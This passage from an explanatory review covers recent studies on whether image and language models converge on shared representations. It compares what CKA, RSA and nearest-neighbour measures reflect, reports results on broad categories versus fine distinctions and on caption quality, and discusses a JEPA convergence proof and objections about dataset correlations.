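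Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recomputing the best match. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA but remained for mutual nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a global trend, so convergence in CKA is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in the kind of thing they compare as well as in scale.

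### Agreement on broad categories

With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may just be the few other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with up to 15 million pictures, which made much closer matches available. In an image model, the nearest neighbour might then be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make. The researchers also used CKA and RSA to compare the models on ImageNet with long captions.

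| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Agreement between image and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neighbours among 1,024 | Broad categories | 0.135 |
| 10 neighbours among 15 million | Fine distinctions | 0.008 |
| CKA | The few strongest directions | 83–92% of that between image models |
| RSA | The ranking of all distances | 51–58% of that between image models |

A score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, but pairs of models of the same kind kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Fine agreement is therefore possible, and images and text mostly lack it. When the neighbourhood was the nearest 1% of the collection, and so grew with it, agreement between images and text stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is agreement about broad categories.

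Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. Agreement by RSA was highest, at 0.75, when only the three strongest directions in each model were included, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. The bias towards simple features is one possible explanation. If a few easy distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, account for most of the variance in both kinds of model, a measure weighted by variance will rate the models as similar even if they differ on harder distinctions.

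Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend, as higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests did not bring the expected increase in agreement with image models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and agreement with an image model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

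With good captions, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3. That is higher than the score for CLIP, which was trained on matched images and captions, but well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result restores the trend for broad categories but leaves the objection about fine distinctions unanswered.

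### What shared representations would show

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which representations must converge. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view of it. If images and text depict the same world, and the paired views in both relate the same states of that world, then the JEPA solutions for images and text are identical up to a rotation. Ordinary language models don't train on such pairs, which may be why they match image models only partly.

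Even if different models' representations agreed completely, the source of that agreement would be uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because the models might share accidental correlations instead. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect broad agreement from overlapping internet data. To test whether agreement comes from the world or the dataset, researchers could train image and language models on pictures and texts from artificial worlds whose true structure they know, giving the pictures and the texts different accidental correlations. Models that recover the world should agree on its structure without reproducing those correlations.
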